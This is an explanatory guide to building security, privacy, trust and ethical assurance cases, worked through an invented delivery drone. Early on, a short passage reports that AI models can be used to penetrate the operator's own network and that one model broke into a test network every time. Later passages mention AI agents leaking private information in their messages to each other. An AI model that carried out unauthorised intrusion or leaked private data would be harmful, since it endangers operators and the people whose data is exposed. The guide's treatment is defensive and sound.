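Better still, the author can look for claims that would remain true even after a break-in. If the drone itself refuses any flight plan that crosses a motorway, an attacker who controls the office network can still disrupt deliveries but can't send drones over traffic. The operator then has to protect only the drone's rules and map, which is a much smaller job than protecting every computer in the office.

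The operator can also use AI models to attack its own network, if it can get access to them. At $168 a run, it could repeat the exercise after every software update. A clean result would also need an expiry date. Every attack would have failed in a test of Zero Energy with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, but in November GPT-6.2 Astra got into the same network every time.

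## How can privacy be argued?

A security case can't settle questions of privacy, because the operator may itself misuse the pictures it protects from attackers. Topcu and colleagues treat data collection itself as a privacy concern, because whoever stores data for a harmless purpose can't foresee who will later obtain it or what they will infer from it. Developers may also collect more data than they need, since recording data is easier than making it useful.

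Consent is not enough to justify the drone's data collection, because only customers give it. They accept the operator's terms when they order, but their neighbours have not agreed to anything and may not even know that the drone has a camera. A driverless car likewise films pedestrians who have no contract with its owner. The top claim of a privacy case therefore has to cover these people too. For the drone, the claim might be: "The operator's handling of pictures and delivery records is acceptable for everyone the drone serves or films."

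### What the drone records, and about whom

The author first has to trace where the data go. In this invented version of the drone:

1. The camera takes 300 pictures as the drone descends.
2. The person detector examines each picture on board.
3. The pictures stay in the drone's memory for up to an hour after landing.
4. A flight log with the time and landing position goes to the office, where another record links it to the customer and the shop.
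5. Every day, the operator publishes the number of households in each district that received a delivery.

*A Survey on Security and Privacy Issues of UAVs* (2021) divides the harms that drones can do to people's privacy into physical (pictures of people at home), location and behaviour. It helps to attach each harm to a particular group:

| Group | What the operator holds | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
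| Customers | Delivery times and shops | Somebody learns when they are at home, or that they buy medicine every week |
| Neighbours | Pictures of gardens and windows | An employee looks at pictures of them sunbathing |
| Passers-by | Time-stamped pictures of the street | A picture proves that they visited a particular address |
| People in hiding | Any of these | A violent former partner finds them |

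The last group is small, but a picture that most neighbours would not mind could endanger one of its members. Topcu and colleagues similarly warn against standards that protect only a hypothetical "average" individual.

The start of this reference gave an example of a privacy claim: "The operator deletes all images of people within an hour of landing and uses them only to land." It looks reasonable but has two problems. If the operator uses the pictures only to land, it has no reason to keep them for an hour afterwards. Also, the software has to know which pictures show people, so the drone would keep a picture of anyone the detector missed. It would be better to delete every picture, and to do it sooner:

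| Subject | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The operator uses landing pictures only to find clear ground | Inspection of which programs can read them, and access logs |
| Minimisation | The camera records no more detail than the detector needs | Tests of the detector with coarser and narrower pictures |
| Retention | The drone erases every picture within a minute of landing | Forensic examination of the memory of randomly chosen drones |
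| Access | Nobody can view a picture before the drone erases it | The relevant part of the security case |
| Re-identification | Nobody can tell from released records which household had a delivery | Attempts by a test team that has public address data |

The minimisation tests could leave the operator with fewer arguments to make. If the detector works just as well with pictures too coarse to show a face, the operator can't justify sharper ones. Processing the pictures on board also helps, because they never have to leave the drone. *No Peeking through My Windows* (2019) proposes this for personal drones, using a computer as small as a Raspberry Pi.

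A written deletion policy would be poor evidence for the retention claim, because an operator that never deleted anything could have the same policy. Forensic examination is better evidence, because ordinary deletion often only marks the memory as free and leaves the picture recoverable. The operator needs a separate rule for crashes, when investigators may want the recordings.

Removing names from the flight log does little to prevent re-identification. If "customer 4821" always receives parcels at the same spot, anyone with a map can find the house. Records of car journeys are just as revealing. In 2013, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and three colleagues studied the mobile phone records of 1.5 million people and found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of them.

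### Finding threats with LINDDUN

LINDDUN, a method from the Belgian university KU Leuven, does for privacy roughly what STRIDE does for security. An analyst draws a diagram of the data flows and looks for seven types of threat at each point. *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (Liao, Bellemans and colleagues, 2026) describes it as one of the most established methods of its kind and adds 100 examples for generative AI. The drone examples below are invented.

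| Threat type | Example |
|---|---|
| Linking | Somebody combines a household's deliveries into a record of its habits |
| Identifying | The landing position reveals who customer 4821 is |
| Non-repudiation | A passer-by can't deny having been at an address |
| Detecting | An onlooker learns that a household had a delivery, without reading any data |
| Data disclosure | The camera records the garden next door as well as the landing spot |
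| Unawareness and unintervenability | Neighbours don't know about the pictures and have no way to object |
| Non-compliance | The operator breaks the law or its own policy |

According to the Open University's *Privacy Threat Modeling Frameworks*, most companies think mainly about data disclosure and non-compliance. A drone operator that considered only those two threats would miss a serious example of detecting. US rules require most drones to broadcast their identity and position by radio, so anyone with a suitable receiver can tell when one stops over a house. If it took off from a pharmacy, they can also guess what was in the parcel. Encrypting every record and erasing every picture would not prevent this. The operator could send all parcels from a shared depot so that the take-off point reveals less, but it would have to record the remaining risk as one it accepts.

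Analysts also need to give a reason for each threat they dismiss. In a worked example from NIST, the US standards institute, a person's sample goes to a technician known for work on a particular disease. The analysts keep linking as a threat because the technician's speciality hints at the diagnosis. They dismiss the other threats, including unawareness, which they rule out because the person has given informed consent. The drone's operator can't rely on consent for neighbours, so it needs another measure, such as a notice to every household under the route and an easy way to object.

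Azam, Michala and colleagues (2022), in *Data Privacy Threat Modelling for Autonomous Systems*, tried STRIDE and LINDDUN on autonomous cars and concluded that neither was sufficient. They criticised LINDDUN partly for relying on assumptions, for instance that a data store will behave as expected. A privacy case can't remove these assumptions, but it can state them in GSN's ovals, where a reviewer can object to them.

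### From an impact assessment to an argument

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organization to carry out a data protection impact assessment when its use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk. The regulation's examples include large-scale monitoring of public places, so an operator filming thousands of streets would probably need an assessment. In it, the organization must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and list measures to address them.

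The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, has drafted a common form for this, the *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026). It has sections for the data, their purposes, any secondary uses, the context and the equipment involved. Public consultation ran until 9 June. The EDPB plans for national authorities to adopt the final version as their only template or make their own templates compatible with it.

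A completed assessment helps whoever writes the privacy case. Its description supplies contexts for the case, its risk assessment supplies threats, and each measure suggests a claim. But an entry such as "the drone erases pictures after one minute" records only what the operator intends. Someone still has to show that the drone does this and that all the measures together are enough. The assessment includes some reasoning about necessity, but an operator can fill in every section without connecting the conclusions to evidence.

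Smith and Hawkins (2026), in *Arguing conformance with data protection principles*, show what the missing argument might look like. They use GSN to argue that a hypothetical system for recording students' attendance obeys the GDPR's data minimisation principle. The principle requires data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for their purpose, so the top claim has three subclaims. For the drone, these might be:

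- **Adequate:** The pictures are clear enough for the detector to find people.
- **Relevant:** Everything in the record has a rational link to landing safely.
- **Limited:** The drone keeps nothing that it doesn't need for landing.

Adequacy is easy to forget because it sets a minimum. If the operator blurred the pictures so heavily that the detector missed people, the blurring would protect their privacy well but violate the data minimisation principle.

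Smith and Hawkins split adequacy further into whose data the system uses, which items and which values. The evidence would be a report justifying each choice and, ideally, an independent audit of that report. They also show how a change can undermine the argument. In one scenario, the university starts using attendance records to predict future attendance. The data are the same, but all three subclaims depend on the purpose and need to be reviewed. The drone's operator would have the same problem if it began using landing pictures to retrain its detector. It would have to argue that the new purpose is compatible with the old one, find a separate legal basis or collect other pictures.

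The study is only a demonstration. Smith and Hawkins didn't write the reports that their argument cites or compare it with what organisations already do, so it is unclear whether the argument would help a regulator make better decisions.

### What differential privacy can support

For the daily delivery counts, the operator can offer mathematical evidence. Differential privacy limits how much a release can depend on any one person or household. A procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one household, and any set S of possible results:

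Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the less an observer can learn about whether a household's records are in the data. If δ (delta) is zero and ε is 0.1, including a household can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.11. A positive δ allows small departures from this limit. It has to be far smaller than one divided by the number of households, because otherwise a procedure that published one randomly chosen household's full record could count as differentially private.

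The operator can meet the definition by adding random noise to each count. If each household counts at most once a day and ε is 0.1, the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14. That much noise hardly matters in a district with 2,000 deliveries but makes the count useless in a district with 6.

The protection weakens with every release. Under basic composition, the epsilons add up, so 30 daily releases at 0.1 give a total of 3. The probability of a particular set of results may then differ by a factor of e^3, or about 20, depending on whether the household is included. If a nosy neighbour thought there was a 50% chance that the household's records were in the data, one release could raise that to at most 52.5%, but 30 could raise it to 95%. (If δ is above zero, the deltas add up as well.)

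This is the worst case, which applies to a household with a delivery every day. A household with nine deliveries in the month affects only nine of the counts, so its total is 0.9 and its factor is about 2.5.

After a year of daily releases, the total is 36.5, which guarantees almost no privacy. Advanced composition, a more refined rule, reduces the total to about 13 if the operator accepts a δ of 1 in 100,000, but that still permits a factor of over 400,000. The operator would do better to publish monthly. If each household is counted at most once a month, twelve releases at 0.1 add up to 1.2, which permits a factor of about 3.3.

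This supports the re-identification claim for the published counts, as long as the operator also shows that it releases nothing else from the same data and that its software adds the noise correctly. It doesn't support the claims about purpose, minimisation, retention or access. It also doesn't protect the neighbours, who appear in the pictures but not in the counts.

Differential privacy doesn't hide facts about groups. If the counts show that nearly every household in a district uses the service, an observer can guess that a particular one does. As Kotevska, Jha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence*, extending protection from individuals to a whole organisation can make the guarantee too weak to be useful. A shop that sends parcels to 200 households a day could change the counts by 200, so a daily ε of 0.1 for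 one household would become 20 for the shop.

### Testing whether a model leaks

If the operator trains its detector on pictures of real gardens, the network may retain some information about those pictures. Testers can look for it with a membership inference attack, in which they try to infer whether a particular picture was in the training data. A simple version uses the network's confidence scores, which are often higher for pictures in the training data.

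Average accuracy is a poor measure of how well an attack identifies training pictures. Suppose an attack recognises 2% of the training pictures with certainty and guesses on every other picture. If half the test pictures come from the training data, it will be right 50.5% of the time, which looks like chance. But in a training set of 100,000 pictures, the attack would expose 2,000. Testers should therefore report how many training pictures an attack finds when it very rarely mistakes other pictures for training pictures.

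Testers can also use an attack to check a claim of differential privacy. In an invented example, the developer says it trained the detector with an ε of 1 and a negligible δ. The testers' attack flags 100 of 1,000 training pictures and 10 of 1,000 others. The ratio of the two rates is 10, but an ε of 1 allows a ratio of at most e, or about 2.7. The gap is too large to be chance, so the claim is false. If the attack had flagged only 20 training pictures, the result would have been consistent with the claim but wouldn't have proved it, since a better attack might produce a larger ratio. Kotevska and colleagues also say that an audit can refute a differential privacy claim but can't certify one.

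Results from large models are mixed. In 2025, Jamie Hayes and colleagues ran strong membership attacks on language models with up to about a billion parameters. In practical settings, the attacks scored below 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Image generators can leak whole pictures. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tried the 350,000 pictures that appeared most often in Stable Diffusion's training data and recovered near-copies of about 100. A person detector can't leak in quite this way because it doesn't output pictures. The operator's stored training pictures are probably a bigger risk than the network.

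Systems that include language models can also repeat private information they received while working. Liao and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 revealed such information 39% of the time, and ChatGPT 57%, in contexts where people would not. Those models are now old, but newer systems can leak in additional ways. Kotevska and colleagues cite a benchmark in which messages between AI agents leaked far more private information than the agents' final answers did, so testers who read only the answers would miss most of the leaks.

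### Claims that fail in combination

Each privacy claim in an assurance case can be true while the top claim is false. Suppose a drone delivery operator gives researchers a flight log containing only customer numbers, shops and delivery times. Nobody can find a house from the log alone. Each drone also broadcasts its location by radio, but not the customer's identity. But a researcher who sees one drone stop at a neighbour's house at 3:12 pm can look up that time in the log, find the customer number and read the household's whole delivery history.

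To make such gaps easier to find, Kotevska and colleagues divide each claim into six parts: what it protects, from which observer, through which channel, what disclosure it permits, what it guarantees and what evidence supports it. A reviewer can then group the claims by observer and ask what each observer could learn from all the channels together. For the flight log, the observer is the researcher and the permitted disclosure is how busy the service is. Naming the researcher as the observer should prompt a reviewer to ask what else the researcher can see.

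Kotevska and colleagues give the example of an imaginary group of research institutions, including a hospital, that train a model together. The hospital's records, its contributions to training and the finished model are all well protected. Yet a partner might combine the model with the public list of members and the timing of each training round to infer when a certain type of hospital took part. Timing does carry information about participation. In one real system, communication time per round rose from about 33 to 275 seconds as the number of participants grew to 96. Nobody has yet shown that the full attack works. Kotevska and colleagues say an analysis using LINDDUN would not identify this threat, because LINDDUN has no category for whether an institution took part.

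The six-part form can't guarantee a complete list of channels, because reviewers can check only the channels somebody has thought of. Assumption A1 in the drone's safety case has the same weakness.

### Few published cases

Searches for "privacy case", "privacy assurance case" and "GDPR argument pattern" found related work but no complete published case for a drone or driverless car. *The Privacy Case* (Ionescu and Engelbrecht, 2016) comes closest to a full example. It applies GSN to a smart electricity grid and derives privacy goals from the concerns of each group involved. Smith and Hawkins's example, a student system, is hypothetical and covers only one principle. *Explainable Compliance Detection with Multi-Hop Natural Language Inference on Assurance Case Structure* (2025) uses the structure of assurance cases to help software compare contracts with GDPR requirements. This comparison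 shows what a company has promised but not what its machines do.

General surveys give privacy little space. Rouff and Watkins, for example, devote about 3 of their 116 pages to it. Companies may have written privacy cases and kept them confidential, but if so, other developers can't learn from them.

Regulators might be receptive to privacy assurance cases. According to *DEMM-Bench* (2026), guidance from the UK's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute already organises explanations of AI systems into claims, arguments and evidence.

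### Standards and rules

Three standards can supply evidence, although none of them requires an assurance case. ISO/IEC 27701 covers how an organisation manages personal information, and since its 2025 edition a company can use it without adopting the related security standard, ISO/IEC 27001. An ISO/IEC 27701 certificate belongs with the claims about the whole company, because it provides little evidence about a particular drone. ISO 31700-1 sets 30 requirements for privacy by design in consumer products, from the first idea to disposal. IEEE 7002 describes a process for dealing with privacy while engineers develop a system.

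European drone rules require operators to register even a very light drone if it carries a sensor that can capture personal data, unless the drone counts as a toy. For riskier flights, which would include most deliveries, operators also need procedures for complying with the GDPR and must carry out an impact assessment when the data protection authority requires one. In the US, the FAA regulates drones mainly for safety and leaves most privacy questions to other laws, many of them state laws. An American operator's privacy case would therefore need a different legal context for each state, or a single standard strict enough for all of them.

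The EU sets carmakers an unusually precise rule for systems that monitor drivers for drowsiness and distraction. These systems may keep only the data they need, must not share it with third parties and must delete it immediately after processing. These requirements could be used almost directly as claims about minimisation, access and retention, but they protect the driver and not the pedestrians whom the car's outward cameras film. In the UK, *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Chapman, 2023) made recommendations to the Department for Transport on personal data in the safety monitoring of automated vehicles.

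The GDPR may change. In October, EU governments agreed their position on a package of amendments. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the governments want to keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes such as "customer 4821". Negotiations over the final text come next. The operator should therefore record the current definition of personal data as a context in its privacy case, so that if the wording changes, reviewers can find every claim that depends on it.

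## How can an assurance case address people's trust and ethical concerns?

A trustworthy drone can still cause an accident if its supervisors misjudge how reliable it is. Suppose its obstacle warning works on 99 landings out of 100. A remote supervisor who thinks the warning never fails may not react the one time it does, and one who thinks it is useless will keep interrupting landings where it works.

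Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. John Lee and Katrina See, who set out the idea in a 2004 review, also wanted trust to change with the conditions. That is difficult because people don't usually write down the conditions their trust depends on. A supervisor who has watched a drone make 500 good landings in sunshine may trust it just as much at dusk. By contrast, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots, ties every claim of trustworthiness to a particular configuration, task and environment.

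Researchers often measure trust with questionnaires, but people don't always act on the attitudes they report. The earlier claim that supervisors take over if, and only if, the obstacle warning fails therefore needs a record of what they do. In an invented trial, a supervisor watches 200 simulated landings, and the warning fails in 20 of them. The supervisor takes over in 12 of those 20, and in 9 of the 180 where the warning worked. The supervisor's decision is therefore correct in 183 of the 200 landings, or 91.5%, but somebody who never took over would score 90%. The assurance case should report the two errors separately, stating that the supervisor missed 40% of the failures and interrupted 5% of the landings where the warning worked.

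Even these figures are probably too optimistic, because a supervisor who sees a failure every ten landings learns to expect one, whereas in service the warning might fail once in thousands of landings. The first unannounced failure is the most realistic test, and each supervisor can take it only once. To claim with 95% confidence that supervisors miss fewer than 5% of first failures, the operator would need to test 59 different supervisors and have none of them miss.

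### Too much trust and too little

Trent Victor and colleagues published a test of this kind in 2018. On a test track, each of 76 drivers supervised a car that drove itself very reliably for about half an hour, then failed to avoid a stationary car or a garbage bag in its path. The researchers had told the drivers about the car's limits, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of them (28%) crashed. Those drivers were looking at the object when they hit it. An eye-tracker showing that the drone's supervisors watch their screens would therefore be weak evidence that they would step in.

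People's expectations are fairly easy to change. In another 2018 study, Moritz Körber and colleagues introduced 40 people to an automated car in a way that either promoted or lowered trust, then put them in a driving simulator. When the car reached an obstacle it could not handle, six people in the trust-promoting group hit the obstacle and nobody in the other group did. But the people with lower trust were more likely to take over in two situations where they had no need to. Warning supervisors about the drone's faults may reduce failures to intervene but increase unnecessary interventions, so an author should measure both after any change to training.

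Air traffic controllers have shown signs of trusting machines too little. Brian Hilburn, Carl Westin and Clark Borst recorded how controllers resolved conflicts between aircraft, then showed them the same solutions disguised as advice from a machine. The controllers rejected about a quarter of their own solutions. They may have distrusted the machine, though people may also choose differently on different days.

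These experiments are several years old, and the automation has improved since, though rarer failures also give people less practice at noticing them.

### What EASA asks for

EASA's Concept Paper includes objectives for human factors and an ethics-based assessment. The assessment uses seven headings from an EU expert group, ranging from human oversight to accountability. EASA wrote Issue 02 of the paper for systems that assist or team up with people, but most of it also makes sense for the drone's remote supervisor. The examples below are invented.

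| Objective | What the applicant must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ET-02 | Ensure there is no risk of overreliance, emotional attachment, addictive behaviour or manipulation | Tests show that supervisors can still oversee the drone |
| ET-04 | Avoid unfair bias that could harm performance and safety | The person detector finds wheelchair users as reliably as other people |
| ET-05 | Tell users that they are dealing with AI, and what it records about them | A notice says that the console logs response times |
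| ET-07 and ET-08 | Teach the new skills that users need, and keep old ones from fading | Supervisors land a simulated drone by hand every month |
| EXP-12 | Give explanations that let users judge whether a decision is appropriate | "Moving 8 m east: person below" |
| EXP-13 | Match the detail to the task, the situation and the user's expertise and trust | One line in an emergency, and the rest afterwards |
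| EXP-15 and EXP-16 | Explain at the right time, with more detail on request | The drone announces a new landing spot before it descends |
| EXP-19 | Warn users of unsafe operating conditions in time for them to act | An alert appears as rain nears the drone's limit |

No test can show that there is "no risk" of overreliance. EASA makes the objective more practical by defining overreliance as the point at which users can no longer oversee the system, and it asks applicants to test whether users still can. But Victor's drivers would probably have passed such a test, since they were looking straight at the object and could have braked. The operator should instead test what supervisors do when a failure comes without warning.

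EXP-13 also has a weakness. EASA suggests that users who trust a system may accept less detailed explanations, while users who trust it less may want more detail. A supervisor who trusted the drone too much would then get the least information about its mistakes. EASA does recognise that an explanation can rightly reduce trust, for instance by reporting a malfunction.

In its 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA says that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests asking whether the person's role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong similarly writes in the World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions, who gives AI the authority* (2026) that somebody can be formally responsible for a decision without the time, information or technical means to control it. A supervisor who has forty drones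 to watch and four seconds to judge a landing is in that position.

The Concept Paper leaves parts of accountability to other authorities, so whoever writes the assurance case has to add a claim about accountability. Naming a responsible person would be weak evidence that supervision works. In a 1998 simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, telling airline pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference to their errors. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this link only in a later analysis, so it may have another cause.

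EASA plans to add an ethics-based assessment to its rules. In *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, Waller writes that applicants would have to avoid unfair bias in every case. Level 2 systems would also have to avoid attachment, addictive behaviour, manipulation and "socially unacceptable characteristics". Waller's list leaves out overreliance, which may come under human factors. Applicants will also need to know whose opinion determines what is socially unacceptable.

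### What aviation professionals think

*Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports a survey in which EASA asked 231 aviation professionals to rate, from 1 to 7, their comfort with, trust in and acceptance of eight hypothetical uses of AI. The overall average was 4.4, slightly above the midpoint of 4, and trust scored lowest at 4.28.

Respondents were most positive about AI that assigns airlines to airport terminals (4.88), a task that has little to do with safety. They were least positive about AI that takes over an air traffic controller's role (comfort score 3.62), because they expected controllers to lose the skills they would need if the AI failed. The next lowest, a system that monitors a pilot's body to estimate workload, averaged 4.18 overall and 3.86 for trust.

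Berlenga reports that 171 people (74%) rejected at least one scenario, although the summary says two thirds. The 74% figure makes respondents seem more hostile than they were. If 16% of respondents rejected each of the eight scenarios independently, about 75% would reject at least one.

When people explained their objections, 30% of their points concerned the AI itself, 28% its effects on people, 11% the use of data and only 6% aviation safety. A safety case would therefore leave many of their objections unanswered. Pilots' associations also worry about data, and ECA and IFALPA's *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation* puts professionals' rights over data first among three urgent challenges.

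Asked who should be accountable when people team up with AI, 39% of respondents chose the organisation that deploys the system and 6% chose the person using it. Between 80% and 98% wanted regulation, depending on the scenario.

The respondents were not a representative sample of the industry. EASA recruited them through its AI community and online channels, 76% worked directly with AI, and 81% were men. The survey also closed in January 2024, before many of them could have used recent AI models. More importantly, it measured attitudes to hypothetical systems, so its results can't establish whether anybody's trust is calibrated. Berlenga concludes from the middling scores that more promotion and information are needed. That would help if the systems deserve more trust than they get, but a score of 4.4 is too high for a bad system.

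### Arguing that a system is ethically acceptable

An ethical assurance case uses the same tree of claims as a safety case to argue that using a system is acceptable. An early version, in *Agent-centred Approach for Assuring Ethics in Dependable Service Systems* (Šljivo, Lisova and Afshar, 2017), argues only that users know enough to judge for themselves, and makes no moral judgement of its own.

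Each decision gets a sensitivity level, which is the sum of two numbers. The first runs from 0, if the user knows about the decision, its causes and its consequences, to 4, if the user doesn't know about it at all. The second is 0 if the user makes the decision, 1 if the system does and 2 if somebody else does. Suppose customers know that a delivery drone may pick a different landing spot, but not when it would or what would happen next. That decision scores 3 + 1 = 4. If an insurer secretly uses their delivery records to set prices, that decision scores 4 + 2 = 6, the maximum. The evidence in the assurance case might include interviews that test whether users understood a consent form.

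This approach respects differences in people's values but protects only users. The neighbours could understand everything about the drone and still object to it.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, has a broader method called trustworthy and ethical assurance, which builds on work by Christopher Burr and David Leslie. A team picks a goal, such as fairness or explainability, and works out what that goal requires during design, development and deployment. The team then writes claims about what it did and attaches evidence for them. The case therefore covers the team's choices, such as whom it consulted, as well as the finished product.

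York's pattern, which Zoe Porter and colleagues published in 2023, starts from the claim that using a particular system for its intended purpose will be ethically acceptable. Its authors call it PRAISE, and it rests on four principles:

- **Beneficence:** The system benefits people.
- **Non-maleficence:** It does not expose them to unacceptable harm.
- **Respect for autonomy:** It does not unduly limit their control over their own lives.
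- **Justice:** The benefits, risks and limits on autonomy are fairly distributed.

Transparency supports all four, since nobody can check the other claims without information. The justice argument differs most from a safety case. A drone service could meet its injury target and still be unjust if one district received the parcels while another bore the noise and risk.

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Trustworthy Assurance for Autonomous Systems* describes a project to combine the York and Turing work, with digital healthcare and mobile robots as its main test cases.

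### One fairness claim, down to its evidence

Suppose the drone's operator claims that the drone shares the risk of injury fairly among the people it flies over. The case's author first has to define "fairly", and decides that no group may face more than twice the average risk. In GSN, this definition goes in a context element.

The risk to a group depends on how often the drone lands near its members and how often the detector misses them. A top claim that no group's risk is more than twice the average can be supported by one subclaim for each factor, both with a limit of 1.4 times the average, because 1.4 × 1.4 is just under 2. Limits of twice the average would be too high. If wheelchair users live where there are twice as many landings, and the detector misses them twice as often, their risk is four times the average, so the top claim is false even though both subclaims are true.

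The subclaim about the detector then needs evidence. Suppose the detector misses 0.5% of people overall, so its limit for wheelchair users is 0.7%. The operator tests it on 300 pictures of wheelchair users and it misses 3, or 1%. With so few pictures, the operator can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 2.6%, more than five times the overall rate. If the detector is as good with wheelchair users as with everyone else, the operator would need around 5,000 pictures to show that it meets the 0.7% limit.

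A further subclaim is that the author has considered the right groups. Minutes of a residents' meeting would be weak evidence of this. Stronger evidence would be that the operator added wheelchair users to its tests after someone at the meeting raised the problem.

No number of pictures can show that "twice the average" is the right limit, so the author has to defend the limit with moral reasons, ideally to the people who face the higher risk. EASA's ET-04 would cover the detector's bias, because the bias affects safety, but probably not a decision to route most flights over one district.

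### Ethical rules inside the machine

Some researchers have tried to build ethical rules into the system itself. In 2016, Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues described an agent that ranks ethical principles by importance and compares plans by the principles they would violate. They used model checking to prove that the agent picks the most ethical plan available, given the information it has.

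If the drone's battery were failing, such a ranking might treat injuring a person as worse than smashing a greenhouse. The drone would then choose the greenhouse over a garden with someone in it, and a model checker could confirm that it always does. The proof depends on the detector, as in the earlier example of landing rules. A strict ranking also ignores probability. The drone would still choose the greenhouse over a field where the chance of hitting somebody was one in a million. To avoid this, the designers would have to decide how much damage justifies how much risk to a person, and people disagree about such questions.

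Alan Winfield and colleagues found a different problem in 2014, with a small robot that predicted the consequences of its actions to stop other robots, which stood in for people, from falling into a hole. It succeeded every time with one robot to save, but with two it often hesitated, and in 14 of 33 trials it saved neither. A proof that a robot picks the best plan at every moment could hold even if the robot keeps switching plans. The assurance case would also need to claim that the robot completes the plans it starts.

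Dieter Vanderelst and Winfield later showed that small changes to a robot of this kind could make it competitive or aggressive. The security case should therefore list the ethical rules as assets.

### The IEEE 7000 series

The engineering association IEEE has published a series of standards on ethical design. IEEE 7000 sets out a process for identifying the values of the people a system affects, ranking those values and turning them into requirements. IEEE 7003 covers bias in algorithms, and IEEE 7009 covers fail-safe design.

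These standards can supply useful records. For the fairness claim, records from following IEEE 7000 would show who raised the problem facing wheelchair users and which requirement dealt with it. They would not show that the operator made the right choice, because two companies could both follow the process and rank speed and quietness in opposite orders.

IEEE 7001 is easier to turn into claims because it defines levels of transparency, from 0 to 5, for five groups of people. At one of the higher levels for users, a person can ask the system why it did something. The groups also include bystanders. EASA sees no need for operational explanations at Level 3B because such a system has no end user, but a bystander might well want to know why a drone is hovering overhead.

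### Can a diagram settle a moral question?

Drawing an argument as a tree doesn't resolve people's disagreements about values. In the Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, people around the world made nearly 40 million choices about whom a driverless car should save. The preference for saving younger people was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries than elsewhere. Answers to an online game may not reflect what people want from real cars, but they suggest that an ethical case could convince people in one country and not in another. Šljivo and colleagues say that regulations usually leave ethics out because of such differences.

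An ethical case may also give a company's preferences more authority than they deserve. "No group faces more than twice the average risk" looks like an engineering limit, but somebody chose it. The person writing the case usually works for the company, so the bias that affects safety cases applies here too, and there is no crash rate to help correct it.

Supporters can reply that somebody has to choose a limit, and that an assurance case at least lets others see it. Without the case, the limit might exist only in a spreadsheet or not at all. A resident who reads the context can ask "Why twice?" and propose a stricter limit. Porter and colleagues intend their pattern for challenging claims as well as justifying them.

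This works only if residents can see the case, understand it and make the operator change it. Few people outside engineering read GSN, so the operator would need a version in plain language. It might also have to pay for an independent adviser to explain the case to residents.

There is little evidence for either view, though a small 2019 experiment supports the worry about false authority. Malin Eiband and colleagues had 30 people use an app that recommended meals, and found that explanations with no real information produced about as much trust as genuine ones. An assurance case is much longer than an app message, and its readers are supposed to be looking for faults, so the effect could be weaker or stronger.

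The published support for the reply is mostly worked examples. Porter and colleagues apply their pattern to an imaginary robotaxi service, which shows that an author can fill it in. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy reports plans for workshops with regulators and developers, and says that the UK government has used the work as a case study. None of this shows that the people affected can find a bad value judgement in a case, or that anyone changes the system when they find one.

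Researchers could use a simple experiment to test whether an ethical case helps residents notice an unfair limit in a delivery plan. They would give two groups the same plan, one with the case and one without, and count how many people in each group notice the limit. Until then, an operator's best evidence that its case encourages people to raise objections is a list of the changes it made in response to them. An empty list may mean that people had no objections or that they could not understand the diagram.

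## What happens when safety, security and privacy requirements conflict?

The drone's safety, security and privacy cases are all about the same machine, so a design change that supports a claim in one can make a claim in another false. For example, encrypting the radio link helps to keep intruders out but may delay a command to stop. Engineers can often resolve such a conflict by changing the design. When they can't, somebody has to decide which claim to weaken or drop, and the assurance case should record who decided and why.

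| Conflict | Safety claim | Competing claim | Shared design decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | Every software version in service has passed the full safety tests | Security: no drone flies with a known exploitable flaw for more than two days | Which version flies while the tests run, and where |
| Recording | Investigators can reconstruct any crash | Privacy: the drone erases every picture within a minute of landing | What the recorder keeps, for how long, and who can read it |
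| Override | A person can always intervene in an emergency | Security: the drone ignores anyone it can't identify | Which commands the drone accepts, and what proof it requires |

### An urgent patch

Suppose somebody finds a flaw in the drone's radio software that would let an outsider send false landing commands. The developer writes a patch in two days, but the safety tests take ten working days. A code of practice from the British engineering institution IET describes this as a clash of cultures, in which security teams want an immediate fix and safety teams want a careful one. Both concerns are reasonable, since a faulty update caused the crashes at Pendleton and AISI's tests showed how quickly AI models can now break into a network.

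The operator could fly the old version, fly the untested one or ground the fleet. It can't easily compare the risks of the first two options, because an attack may suddenly become much more likely if someone publishes the flaw. Grounding the fleet protects people but also lets anyone who publishes a flaw shut down the service.

It is better to make the retest smaller. If the radio software runs on its own computer and can pass only a short list of commands to the flight controller, the operator can argue that the patch doesn't affect height sensing. The operator needs evidence of this separation before a flaw appears. Using more test drones also shortens the retest. Supporting the height-sensing claim takes about 3,000 landings without a failure, which twenty patched drones could complete in five days if each landed 30 times a day in an empty field.

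The operator might record its decision like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | From day 2, only patched drones fly, and they stay over empty fields until they pass the tests |
| Change to the claims | The safety claim now covers only versions that fly over people |
| Rejected options | Deliveries with the old version, or with the untested one |
| Remaining risk | Deliveries stop for about five days, and a new fault could destroy some drones |
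| Accepted by | The operator's accountable manager and the regulator, with names and dates |
| Review | After 3,000 landings, or at once if a patched drone misreads its height |

In GSN, the author can attach this entry as context to both claims. The second row is easy to forget, but if the safety claim still covered every version in service, it would be false as soon as the first patched drone took off.

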